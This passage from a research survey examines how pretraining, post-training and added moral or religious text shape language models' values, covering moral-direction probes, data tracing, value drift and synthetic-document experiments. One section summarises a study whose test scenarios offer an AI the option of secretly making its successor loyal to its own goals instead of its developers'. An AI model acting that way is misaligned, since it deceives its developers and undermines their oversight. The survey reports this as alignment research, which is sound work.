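Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention of religion in the documents where OpenAI and Anthropic describe how their models should behave. They think the omission may be a side effect of training that rewards secular, therapeutic or procedural advice. These findings don't show that developers set out to exclude religion.

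### When leaving religion out is right

A secular answer to a secular question may be the right one. Someone who asks how old the universe is probably wants a number. GPT-5.4 answered that it is about 13.8 billion years old, and AllFaith counts that answer against the model because it doesn't mention religion. Unrequested talk of God can also seem intrusive to a person in distress, and a model that brings up religion has to select which one. Users who want a religious answer can ask for it, and Graham and Noble's results suggest that Christians who do so will usually get an answer they recognize.

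Wingate and colleagues reply that secularism isn't necessarily neutral. In their informal tests, models often told users to talk to someone they knew, such as a friend or a coach, but seldom mentioned clergy. The models also recommended meditation but not prayer. This objection is most convincing when an answer already lists people who could help. Such an answer can add "or someone from your religious community, if you have one" without assuming the user is religious.

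The researchers' stated goal is calibration, which Axios describes as recognizing when religious resources are relevant without assuming that the user wants them. AllFaith's main score doesn't measure this, because a model that ended every answer by recommending a rabbi would get a perfect score, even though some questions, such as the one about the age of the universe, don't call for it.

The same paper contains a better measure, which is how closely the models' mentions of religion tracked people's expectations of it. Across all 343 questions, the correlation between the two was 0.257, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would mean no relation. So the models are poor at picking out the questions on which people expect religion to come up, and mentioning it more often wouldn't fix that by itself.

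Calibration also requires deciding whose expectations count. The survey covered only US adults, and a model tuned to their average could say too much about religion for a typical user in Sweden and too little for one in Nigeria. It might also satisfy neither a devout Catholic nor an atheist in the United States, since the religious respondents expected more mentions of religion than the others did.

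Wingate and colleagues suggest that models could ask users whether they would welcome a religious perspective, which would avoid some of this. The Gospel Coalition wants models to answer questions about a religion from that religion's viewpoint, then offer the views of others. That works well for "What is the gospel?" But Muslims, who regard Jesus as a prophet, may also ask "Who is Jesus?" A developer following this rule would have to decide which religion the question belongs to.

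## Where in training do a model's moral judgments come from?

By the end of pretraining, a model can tell right from wrong in simple cases, and it probably learns this from writing of every kind. Post-training has more influence than pretraining on which views the assistant expresses. Adding moral text to pretraining is therefore more likely to improve a model's knowledge of particular traditions than to change its default answers.

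### Moral directions inside models

At each layer of processing, a model represents the text so far as a list of thousands of numbers, called a hidden state. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for moral concepts in these numbers. They relied on moral foundations theory, in which psychologists sort moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They collected about 200 short scenarios for each foundation and a similar number about ordinary social conventions. At any layer, the direction for care is

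v = (average hidden state for care scenarios) − (average hidden state for comparison scenarios)

scaled to a length of one. The dot product of v with the hidden state of a new text gives a score for how strongly the model registers the text as a matter of care.

Yu and colleagues tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation, using seven base models (models before post-training) and the post-trained version of each. In every base model, all five directions separated the relevant posts from a baseline of social conventions, but often only slightly, with scores differing by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. The weakest direction's score might pick out the relevant post in a pair only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also chose the layer that worked best for each direction, which inflates the results.

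Post-training strengthened some directions and weakened others, depending on the developer. The separation for care grew by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B, and that for sanctity grew by 0.25 in Mistral-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B, all five separations shrank, by 0.09 to 0.34. The separations in Llama-3.1-70B changed little, but its directions became more consistent. Moral posts scored below the baseline at 25% of its layers before post-training and 3% after.

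The directions also affect what models say. When the researchers added a foundation's direction to a model's hidden state while it answered a moral questionnaire, the answers moved toward that foundation, and subtracting the direction moved them away. This worked for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. Post-training made Mistral-7B about 20 times as responsive to such changes, but made the Qwen models only a quarter to half as responsive. So post-training can greatly alter how much a concept influences answers, even if the model already represented the concept beforehand.

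Yu and colleagues conclude that the moral structure comes from ordinary web text. This is a little too strong, because developers often mix instructions and worked answers into the later part of pretraining, as the K2 Team did. The foundations are also very broad. A direction for sanctity may help a model identify passages about purity, but it doesn't contain Jewish or Hindu purity rules.

### One circuit for many kinds of judgment

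Recognizing a moral topic is different from judging conduct. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) asked whether models have components used only for moral judgment. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by a word or two. Some pairs involved morality, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, and others involved prudence, etiquette, taste or evidence, such as greeting or avoiding the host at a party. Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and the researchers kept 227 on which the raters largely agreed. They then gave the phrases to 14 open models with up to 14 billion parameters and compared how likely each model was to continue with words like "right" or "wrong".

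The researchers had already used a separate set of pairs to identify, in each model, ten attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier in the text) that strongly affected moral answers. To measure a head's effect, they ran the model on the worse phrase, replaced that head's output with its output from the better phrase, and recorded how much the answer changed. They then calculated the ten heads' share of the total effect, both on moral pairs and on the others. The ratio between the two shares was 1.00, or 0.90 when the prompt left out the word "morally", whereas specifically moral heads would have a larger share on moral pairs.

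Removing these heads cut the models' preference for the better phrase by a median of 23% on moral pairs and 28% on the other kinds of judgment. On 400 scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, it removed 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, compared with 1% to 3% for ten heads chosen at random. The heads also accounted for a similar share of the effect on pairs such as winning or losing a village raffle, which involve no judgment of anyone's conduct.

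Post-training left this organization mostly intact. The pattern of effects across heads in each base model correlated at 0.87 to 0.97 with the pattern in its post-trained version. *Value Entanglement* (2026) found a related kind of mixing. Models' internal measures of moral goodness correlated with their measures of good grammar and economic value, including in base models.

Models can still identify which standard applies. When Liga and colleagues had them complete a phrase ending in "is a matter of", the most probable standard matched the raters' choice in 81% to 92% of cases. But that information had little effect on the verdicts. Deleting the internal direction for moral words reduced the preference on moral pairs by only 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models tested.

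These findings count against the idea that models store moral knowledge separately and can learn it only from scripture and philosophy. If models judge a theft and a rude remark with the same components, they could develop those components from restaurant reviews and etiquette columns as well as sermons. This is an inference, since the study didn't trace which texts trained the heads. The result also applies mainly to one-word verdicts. When the task was to choose between two options, the ten heads clearly mattered in only about half of the models.

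None of the phrases required specialized knowledge either. To judge whether a particular loan counts as usury in Islamic law, a model needs rules that a shared circuit for judgment does not supply. The experiments with invented facts suggest that whether a model learns such rules depends on how often they appear in its training data.

### Matching answers to training documents

The Allen Institute for AI has published the training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, so researchers can search it for the wording of the model's answers. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds runs of words in an answer that also appear in the training data, keeps the longest and rarest, and retrieves up to ten documents containing each one.

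Farid and colleagues applied the tool to 26,382 English answers that OLMo 2 gave to moral questions. Of the matching documents, 96.4% came from pretraining, 0.8% from midtraining and 2.8% from post-training. Almost all of the model's training text was pretraining text, so the high pretraining share does not by itself show that the model's moral reasoning comes from that stage. The table compares these shares with the size of each stage, using counts from Liu and colleagues.

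| Stage | Share of all training tokens | Share of all training documents | Share of matching documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 99.2% | 97.4% | 96.4% |
| Midtraining | 0.7% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| Post-training | 0.03% | 0.05% | 2.8% |

Post-training documents turn up among the matches about 80 times as often as their share of tokens would suggest, and about 50 times as often as their share of documents would. This does not show that post-training taught the model its morals. The prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning in a fixed format, and post-training data contains a lot of text in that style. A match on a phrase that introduces a reasoning step is not evidence of where a moral view came from.

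Both research teams warn that wording shared between a model's answer and a training page is poor evidence that the page caused the model's judgment. A model might learn that cruelty is wrong from millions of pages without repeating a rare phrase from any of them, or it might repeat a phrase from a page that had no effect on its judgment.

About 3% of the text in the answers matched training documents, which Farid and colleagues take as a sign that the model abstracts from what it has read instead of copying it. But the tool keeps at most about one match for every 20 tokens, which partly explains the low figure. A better argument against copying is that right and wrong answers matched the training data equally often. If the model got answers right by reciting memorized judgments, its right answers should have matched more often.

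The most frequent matches in English were a textbook chapter on ethical decisions in management, a debate page about utilitarianism and an American pastor's blog. No founding text of any tradition was among the top ten. This fits the earlier finding that there is far more commentary than primary text, but it doesn't show that primary texts had no influence. A model writing modern English would rarely share a long phrase with a Victorian translation of Aristotle, even if it had learned a lot from the book. Some prompts also named an ethical theory, which made matches with pages about that theory more likely.

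### What stories and advice can teach

Most writing that judges conduct appears in sources such as novels, advice columns and forum posts about roommates, where people hurt, help and blame one another, rather than in moral philosophy or scripture. When a character in a story reads a friend's diary without permission, a model has to predict that the friend will be angry and that the character will feel guilty or make excuses. A model that predicts such reactions well has learned much of what people consider a betrayal of trust, even if the story never states a principle.

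OLMo 2's results on the ETHICS benchmark are consistent with this. Its agreement with human labels was 0.98 on commonsense cases, 0.81 on duty and 0.79 on justice. In the commonsense cases, the wording its answers shared with training documents contained almost no philosophical vocabulary. This evidence is only suggestive, because the commonsense cases may be easier and a model can learn from philosophy without using its terms.

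If everyday writing teaches morality, the weights of other topics matter too. When Wettig and colleagues tuned their mixture for exam questions, pages about family and relationships almost disappeared. Religious text was cut less, so a developer who looked only at religious text would have missed the larger cut.

However, everyday writing mostly conveys the opinions common in its time, and moral philosophers and religious reformers have often written to challenge those opinions. A novel from a slaveholding society may mention slavery without questioning it, while an abolitionist sermon argues that it is a sin. A model trained only on such novels could predict that society's judgments very well and still lack the arguments against them.

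Ordinary stories also rarely explain a tradition's detailed rules. Someone could read thousands of novels without learning how Islamic law divides an estate among a widow, two daughters and a brother. The tests in these studies can't reveal such gaps, because they mostly use cases nearly everyone agrees on. One of the ETHICS scenarios that Liga and colleagues used involves smothering a crying baby. People know this is wrong without having read Kant, so a model that scores well might still benefit from training on his work.

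### What post-training changes

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions of four base models, of 3 billion to 8 billion parameters, through post-training. At intervals, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

The first step was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains on example answers. The researchers compared two popular sets of examples. WildChat consists of real conversations with ChatGPT, and Alpaca consists of synthetic instructions and responses. After training on WildChat, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters was 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer about immigration, and nearly all of this change came in the first tenth of training. After training on Alpaca, the same model was hardly more neutral, but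 it was 15 percentage points more likely to give a supportive answer.

The examples had the same leanings. On the topics tested, 72% of the sampled WildChat answers were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca answers were supportive. Both datasets were meant to make models better at conversation or at following instructions, and the opinions were unintended. A secular default could arise in the same way. If the example answers about grief recommend therapy and never mention clergy, a model may soon do the same, whatever its pretraining data contained.

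The next step, preference optimization, trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. With two standard datasets, this changed opinions much less, seemingly because the better and worse answers usually took the same position and differed mainly in style. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, although one algorithm raised support on climate change by 27 points.

When the researchers built pairs of answers that took opposite positions, the results depended on the training algorithm. PPO, which penalizes departures from the fine-tuned model, changed almost nothing. DPO greatly strengthened the model's support for immigration when the preferred answers supported it, but moved the model only partway toward opposition when the preferred answers opposed it.

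This study didn't examine pretraining, and its starting point is hard to interpret because a base model has no settled way of answering questions. If asked about immigration, it may continue with an encyclopedia entry one time and an angry forum post the next. Some of the early change must come from the model learning to answer consistently.

Other evidence suggests that leanings from pretraining can persist. A reward model scores candidate answers during post-training, so its leanings influence the assistant's. Developers usually make one by further training an existing language model on human preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models based on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They asked, in many different wordings, what single word names the greatest thing ever, and recorded each model's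 score for every possible answer.

Reward models based on Gemma preferred words about relationships, such as "love", while those based on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom. The Gemma-based models also ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher, while the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher. The difference between relationships and achievement already appeared in the two base models that the researchers checked. It also persisted when they used identical preference data to train their own reward models from Gemma and Llama.

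This is good evidence that pretraining has effects that later training doesn't easily remove. The effect was medium-sized, though, and the study measured it in one-word answers, which are very different from moral advice. Gemma and Llama also differ in many ways besides the moral writing in their training data, so a developer can't use the result to decide which texts to add.

### Selecting a character or installing values

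Pretraining teaches a model to continue text by every sort of writer. People who emphasize this stage argue that the model therefore learns to write as many characters, such as a patient teacher, an internet troll or a parish priest, and that post-training makes one of them the default. Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic set out this view in 2026 as the "persona selection model". It would explain why a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's opinions, since the model would only have to switch to a character it had already learned. It also fits Graham and Noble's finding that models' answers were much more Christian when the question mentioned Christianity. If the view is right, a developer can't select a character that pretraining never taught.

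The best reply is that if pretraining supplies nearly every view people have published, it rules out very little, and post-training decides almost everything a user will notice. The same Llama model became neutral or supportive on immigration depending on its post-training dataset, which nobody had designed to teach opinions. O'Neill and colleagues' experiments with invented facts showed that training after pretraining can also add new content. Post-training datasets are large enough to teach a good deal of it. OLMo 2's contained 1.6 billion tokens, about 1,600 times the length of the King James Bible.

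The two accounts predict the same results for most of the opinions researchers have tested. Neutrality and support for immigration are both common online, so Bhatia and colleagues' results could reflect either selection or installation. DPO did not completely reverse a model's position, but this limit may come from the earlier fine-tuning rather than from pretraining, because DPO keeps a model close to its fine-tuned version.

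A better test of whether post-training can teach new ways of reasoning, or only select among those learned in pretraining, would use one that hardly appears in the pretraining data. Models have already learned to reason like English-speaking Christians, so a developer who wants a model to do this more often should probably change the example answers used in post-training. For a community with a few dozen books, the right approach depends on what post-training can do. If it only selects, it would produce an outsider's imitation, and the community's writing would have to go into pretraining. If it can teach new ways of reasoning, a few million tokens of worked cases might be enough. O'Neill and colleagues' experiments give some support to the second possibility, but they taught isolated facts, while a legal tradition consists of thousands of rulings that depend on one another. Their models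 also forgot much of what they had learned as they learned new facts.

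## Does adding moral or religious text change how models behave?

Adding text that makes up 1% or less of the training data can change how a model behaves. The best evidence comes from experiments using documents that language models generated for training, many of them about how an AI should act. Researchers have also trained models on scripture, philosophy and law, but those experiments are smaller, and most lack the comparisons needed to show whether the content of the text caused the change in behavior.

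### Training on scripture

In *Measuring Spiritual Values and Biases of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 355 million parameters, on one short religious canon at a time (the Bible has about a million tokens). They then gave the model four solved examples and asked it to identify hate speech against religious groups. A second model sorted GPT-2's replies into "hate speech", "no hate speech" and "unclear". The overall F1 score, where 100 is perfect, rose from 53.3 before the extra training to 54.4 with the Pali Canon, 56.9 with the Quran, 59.9 with the Tanakh (the Hebrew Bible), 62.4 with the Christian Bible and 67.1 with the Vedas.

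Liu and colleagues conclude that the spiritual content of these texts can help with such tasks. But a group's own canon was not especially useful for training the model to recognize hatred of that group.

| Target of the hate speech | Before | After the group's own canon | After the Vedas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buddhists | 34.4 | 36.4 | 41.7 |
| Christians | 36.9 | 43.7 | 45.4 |
| Hindus | 36.3 | 43.1 | 43.1 |
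| Jews | 54.5 | 60.2 | 69.5 |
| Muslims | 53.3 | 56.3 | 66.6 |

For every other group, training on the Vedas produced higher scores than training on that group's own scripture, which is hard to explain if the model was learning about particular religions. The model may have just become more likely to answer "hate speech". If half the texts in a test are hateful, a model that always gives that answer gets an F1 score of 67. The experiment had no secular comparison text, such as a Victorian novel, so the religious content may not have mattered.

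In the same paper, Liu and colleagues gave about 15 existing models a questionnaire that the Pew Research Center uses to sort Americans by religiosity. They had expected secular answers, but only one model fell in the most secular group. They also report that models with more religious answers were better at detecting hate speech. That finding is based on six models, and much of the pattern comes from one of them, Vicuna, which scored 9.2. A model probably has to answer "yes" very rarely to score that low.

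Later work has not settled the question. Gloo's advertised gains on faith have the weakness described earlier, since the questions didn't ask for a Christian answer. The design of Tekparmak's *Weird-SFT Religious Behavioral-Attribute LoRA Adapters* is more interesting. Tekparmak trained 27 small add-ons to a 4-billion-parameter model, each on about 90 first-person statements about a devout person's habits, such as diet, dress or prayer times. None of the statements names the religion or expresses a value. If a model took on the religion's values, it would have had to infer them from these habits.

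Training on religious text can also have very little effect on a model's output. *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023) describes speech recognition models trained on readings of the New Testament, whose output showed little bias compared with that of models trained on other material. Training text has more opportunity to influence a chatbot answering an open question, because the chatbot has far more freedom in what it writes than a speech recognizer, which has to follow the recording.

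### Training on philosophy and law

In 2023, Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3 on a few million tokens of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's works. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers to each from the model without picking the best ones. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work then tried to identify his answer among the five. They succeeded 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing and the 80% the researchers had predicted. On two questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own.

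This comes closer than the scripture experiments to testing whether a model can reason within a school of thought. However, GPT-3's pretraining data probably included a good deal of text by and about Dennett, and the quiz included no answers from GPT-3 without the extra training. A fluent imitation of Dennett's style could also fool a reader even if he would have rejected the argument.

Legal corpora are much larger, and the gains are better documented. In 2021, Zheng, Guha and colleagues trained a version of BERT, an early language model, on about 3.5 million US court decisions. It scored 7.2 points higher than ordinary BERT on multiple-choice questions about which legal holding a citation refers to. The gain was largest on the tasks that most resembled the training text. In 2022, Henderson, Krass and colleagues released the Pile of Law, a collection of 256 GB of court opinions, contracts,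 regulations and other legal writing. In 2024, Colombo and colleagues further trained Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 30 billion tokens of legal text, then instruction-tuned it on data that included legal tasks. The resulting model, SaulLM-7B, scored about 11% higher on a broad legal benchmark than the best open general-purpose model of its size.

Training on tens of billions of tokens of legal text can make a model better at legal work. Tests of legal work don't measure whether the model gives fairer advice or respects the law more, and a model that understands tax law better could also help someone evade taxes.

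### Scripture in the prompt

The Institute for a Christian Machine Intelligence, Tim Hwang's group, has tried adding scripture to the prompts of already trained models. Its VirtueBench benchmark tests the four cardinal virtues of prudence, justice, courage and temperance. In each scenario, the model must choose between a virtuous act that requires a sacrifice and an alternative that is easy to excuse. According to the summary in *FaithfulBench*, models that could identify the virtuous act in the abstract chose it far less often in these scenarios, and courage was the weakest virtue across several generations of models.

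In the interview *Tim Hwang on The Pope's Encyclical, Aquinas on AI Cognition, VirtueBench* (2026), Hwang says that putting the psalms in the prompt with no other context produced a statistically significant improvement, which appeared in larger models but not in smaller ones. In related work, the institute found that scripture changed how a model played the Ultimatum Game when the model had room to deliberate before answering. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing.

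Drexel cites the institute's results, but they are poor evidence about what to put in training data, because prompting and training change different things. Let θ stand for the model's parameters. A prompting experiment compares

p(answer | question; θ) with p(answer | psalm, question; θ)

while a training experiment compares

p(answer | question; θ) with p(answer | question; θ′)

where θ′ are the parameters after training on the psalm. In the first case the parameters stay the same and the psalm affects only that conversation. In the second, the psalm is gone by the time the question arrives, and any influence must come from small parameter changes that also had to accommodate everything else in the training data.

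A passage also takes up a much larger share of a prompt than of a training run. The 23rd Psalm is about 160 tokens long in English, so if it were added to a dilemma of the same length, it would make up half the prompt. One copy in a training run of 15 trillion tokens would account for about one token in 90 billion.

A psalm in the prompt may also change a model's answer by indicating that the user is religious or that the question is about virtue. The difference between large and small models fits this explanation, since larger models should be better at predicting how people who quote the psalms tend to reason. Researchers could test this by replacing the psalms with love sonnets of the same length, a passage from a Stoic philosopher, or a plain request to choose the virtuous option.

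*FaithfulBench* shows that adding a short text to the prompt can change a model's advice without changing its parameters. It put 555 dilemmas from eight traditions, one of them secular philosophy, to five recent models. After each model's first answer, the user pushed for a more convenient one. Two judge models then scored the conversation from −1, for advice that went against the user's tradition, to +1, for advice that a wise adherent would endorse. With no information about the user, the average score after this push was 0.20. Adding one line that identified the user as a practicing member of the tradition raised it to 0.54, and a one-page guide to the tradition raised it to 0.81.

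In one case, a Catholic user had to decide whether to approve assisted death for a dying father. GPT-5.6 Terra, which had been told about the user's faith, first explained why the Church forbids it and described good palliative care as the compassionate alternative. When the user asked it to set the faith aside, it agreed and gave the father's choice great weight, and its score fell from +1 to −1. The guide made such reversals less common. In matched conversations with this kind of pressure, a model gave way with the single line but held firm with the guide in 424 cases, and the reverse happened in 54.

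Part of the guide's advantage comes from the test design. The judges read the same guide before scoring, so a model with the guide in its prompt had seen part of the marking scheme. A language model also drafted the guides, under human direction, so their success is better evidence that clear modern summaries help than that scripture does.

### Documents written to instill values

Some researchers have written new training text to change how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on text about AI systems affects how it acts when it plays one. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For two of the models, about 1% of the tokens came from synthetic documents in which an AI makes a high-stakes choice between two options. The documents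 included news stories, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction, and explained why the AI rejected one of the options.

The test put the model in a similar position and offered two choices. For instance, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The table shows how often models chose the bad option before any post-training. The researchers had written documents to match the questions in the first column, but none for the second.

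| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The third row serves as a control. Its documents about badly behaved AI had the same subject and format as the others but did not improve the model's choices. The improvement in the fourth row must therefore come from what the AI in that row's documents does and why, rather than from clean synthetic prose about AI.

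Even a 1% share provided a lot of text per test question. For each question in the first column, the researchers wrote an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI chooses well. At roughly 740 tokens each, that is about two million tokens, or twice the length of the King James Bible. The model also improved on the other questions, which shows that it learned more than a list of answers, although these questions came from the same generator and concerned the same sorts of risk.

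The effect shrank in post-training but did not disappear. All the models went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. When the prompt also told them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on good examples. The gap was 25 percentage points, down from 36 before post-training.

More surprisingly, after post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI chose better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to suppress in post-training. If so, the behavior described in pretraining text won't always show up in the finished assistant.

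Adding the documents only in the last 10% of training gave most of the benefit, and scores on general capability tests fell by at most four percentage points. But the main test gave only two options, and a model that picks the right one may still behave badly when it has to plan and act over many steps.

### Five million tokens about compassion

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, used far less text and focused on a value that developers rarely target. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on synthetic documents that linked being a helpful and honest AI with compassion for animals. The paper's counts of these documents range from 2,200 to 3,000. They held 5.12 million tokens, about five times the length of the King James Bible.

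The documents looked like institutional reports and policy papers. They described organizations that took animal welfare into account and got better results, without telling the reader to care about animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found references to trusted institutions especially effective. On a 26-question benchmark of moral reasoning about animals, a model trained on the documents scored 77%, compared with 40% for a model trained on compassionate answers to users' questions. The benefit extended to questions about compassion for humans.

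It isn't clear that the document format caused the difference. The model trained on documents had 27 times as much text to learn from as the model trained on answers, which learned from only about 0.19 million tokens because that kind of training skips the users' questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the answers, and it may have graded answers higher if they resembled its own writing about welfare. The researchers also developed the benchmark alongside the training experiments.

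The paper is inconsistent about whether the change lasted. According to its list of contributions, the gains survive ordinary fine-tuning, but according to its abstract, the advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. Developers use hundreds of thousands or millions of examples in post-training, so if the abstract is right, a developer would have to add more compassionate text at that stage to keep the advantage.

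### Moral reflections from the start of pretraining

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, added short moral comments to ordinary web pages throughout pretraining. They used a classifier to find the harmful pages in 500 billion tokens of text, then selected these and an equal volume of harmless ones, together about 10% of all documents. At a random point in each selected page, they inserted a first-person reflection, averaging 53 tokens, in which an assistant considers what it has just read in light of a written constitution. Another language model wrote the reflections, which added about 2.7 billion tokens, or 0.55% of the mixture.

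The researchers trained several versions of a model with 3 billion parameters. One was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, one only in midtraining, and others not at all. The first two were trained on the same tokens, so only the timing differed. Every version then had the same post-training, with answers written in the voice of the same assistant.

Reflections added only at the end had little effect on the models' values. On moral dilemmas that the training never targeted, the model that had seen reflections from the start made the risky choice 19 percentage points less often than the late version and 18 points less often than the ordinary model. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, whereas the late and ordinary versions ranked learning and creativity highest. Adding reflections only in midtraining worked at least as well as including them from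 the start for resisting users' attempts to trick the model into giving harmful help.

Tice and colleagues got most of their benefit from the last tenth of training, so the two studies' findings on timing seem to conflict. This may be because Tice and colleagues' questions closely resembled the situations in the documents, while the other study's dilemmas required a model to extend a constitution's principles to cases it didn't cover. If so, late training may be enough to teach conduct in familiar situations, and an earlier start may help with unfamiliar ones.

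The advantage of an early start on the dilemmas also depended on scale. It was about 4 points with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, so a small experiment could miss an effect that would appear in a larger model.

Minder and colleagues also varied the comments at the smaller scale. When they replaced the reflections with summaries of the page, or wrote the moral comments in the third person, the model did only about as well as an ordinary one on questions about the constitution. The summary result shows that extra synthetic text wasn't enough. The third-person result is more surprising, because those comments also judged the page. It suggests that the model had to read the comments as the assistant's own voice to benefit from them.

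The benefit on the dilemmas also depended on post-training, and appeared only when the example answers matched the voice and values of the reflections. But some of what the model learned came from pretraining alone. The researchers removed every post-training example that cited a given article of the constitution, then counted how often each model still cited it. On average, the model with early reflections cited it at 21% of its usual rate, while the ordinary model never cited it.

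The new values persisted fairly well through further training. After 60,000 examples about chemistry, all the models did worse on the constitution and the dilemmas, but those with early reflections still did better than the others. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples restored most of what the models had lost.

The evidence is limited mainly by the models' small size, the single training configuration, and the tests used. The tests compared the probabilities a model gave to fixed options, because these models often hedged or refused when answering freely. The researchers also wrote the constitution test themselves, to match the constitution that the reflections were based on.

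### From stories about AI to old canons

The three studies show that a small share of a mixture can affect values, but a canon is too short to supply that share. Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion tokens of good examples, and Minder and colleagues used 2.7 billion. Each amount equals thousands of Bibles, with little or no repeated text. Thirty passes through the Bible, near the upper end of the useful range found earlier, would supply only 30 million tokens. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used fewer in their compassion study, but they trained a finished model on those documents alone, without mixing in trillions of other tokens.

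The new documents also describe the model's role in the test. A story about an AI that accepts being shut down is directly relevant when someone asks an AI whether it would accept being shut down. The Book of Ruth is about a widow's loyalty to her mother-in-law, so a model would have to infer what that loyalty implies for an assistant. It might be able to, since the base models that Yu and colleagues studied already represent loyalty as a general concept. But if moral comments lose most of their effect when written in the third person instead of the first, stories like Ruth's may have even less effect.

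A third difference is that synthetic documents can be more consistent than scripture. They can make the same point thousands of times, while the Bible contains both the command to love one's enemies and the conquest of Canaan. Believers rely on centuries of commentary to reconcile such passages. The compassion documents also showed kindness leading to good outcomes, whereas scripture often praises people who suffered for doing the right thing. That may be a better moral lesson, but nobody knows whether training on it is as effective.

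The wording of moral text can matter as much as its message. Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Creed*, wrote the same core safety rules in four ways and used each to fine-tune three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. A version without identity language improved safety more than a closely matched version that read like a creed about the model's identity. If researchers had compared the creed only with models without this fine-tuning, they might have attributed an effect of the rules to the religious form.

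Explicit explanations seem to help. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to judge everyday situations and write rules of thumb about them. In every setting, both models performed better when the training examples also identified the moral foundations involved, such as care or fairness. This also favors commentary, which usually explains which principle a story illustrates.

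The reflections in Minder and colleagues' study are a kind of commentary, and the method could work for a religion. A developer could replace the constitution with the teachings of one school of Jewish or Islamic law and have a model comment on web pages from that point of view. This would test whether a tradition's reasoning can influence a model when presented in a modern, explicit form, but not what effect the original texts would have on their own.

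### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests whether giving an old canon more weight in pretraining changes a model's moral reasoning. Testing this would require varying the text and the number of repetitions separately while keeping everything else the same.

Suppose researchers assemble a Christian library of 10 million tokens, with scripture and later classics in old translations. They add it to pretraining runs of 500 billion tokens for a model with 3 billion parameters, replacing an equal amount of web text each time. The library could appear 4, 20 or 100 times:

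| Passes | Tokens from the library | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 million | 0.008% |
| 20 | 200 million | 0.04% |
| 100 | 1 billion | 0.2% |

The first two levels are within the range where repetition usually helps, and the third is well beyond it. At each level, other runs would use the same number of tokens from a different source:

| Added text | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
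| Secular books of the same age and style, such as old translations of Greek historians | To separate religious content from old-fashioned prose |
| Another tradition's classics in translations of the same age | To see whether each canon helps most with its own tradition |
| Modern Christian commentary, with no repetition | To compare a canon with writing about it |
| Synthetic first-person reflections based on the Christian library | To compare old text with the format that has worked best so far |

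The first two sources would have the same size and number of passes as the Christian library. For any test, the effect of the canon's content would be

effect = score with the canon − score with the secular books

at the same number of passes. Comparing the canon only with a model that had no added text would mix this effect with those of archaic language, long sentences and repetition. The second tradition would guard against the problem in the GPT-2 experiment, where the Vedas helped with every group. If Buddhist texts improved answers about Christian ethics as much as Christian texts did, the model would have learned something general, or only picked up a new tone.

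The tests would have to cover all three ways of representing a tradition. For recall, researchers could ask about obscure passages, since the model would know the famous ones from other pages. For reasoning, they could write new cases and have scholars grade the answers without being told which model produced them. For unprompted use, they would need to ask everyday questions that don't mention religion, including some for which a religious answer would be out of place.

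The reasoning test should name a particular school. *FaithfulBench* first used one guide for six families of Protestant churches, and average scores ranged from 0.79 on Lutheran cases to 0.32 on Methodist ones. It then had a language model answer 50 pastoral questions from the authoritative texts of seven Protestant traditions. The seven answers gave the same practical advice on 78% of the questions and disagreed in substance on 16%. An experiment that graded every answer by one church's standard could wrongly score a Methodist answer as a bad Christian one.

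Researchers would give all these tests before and after post-training. Base models are hard to question, so the first round would compare the probabilities of fixed answers, and the second would add free answers. Each model should also get two kinds of post-training, one with ordinary example answers and one that includes answers drawing on the tradition. The results on matching voices suggest that a canon's effect could appear only after the second kind, so researchers who left it out might wrongly conclude that the canon had taught the model nothing.

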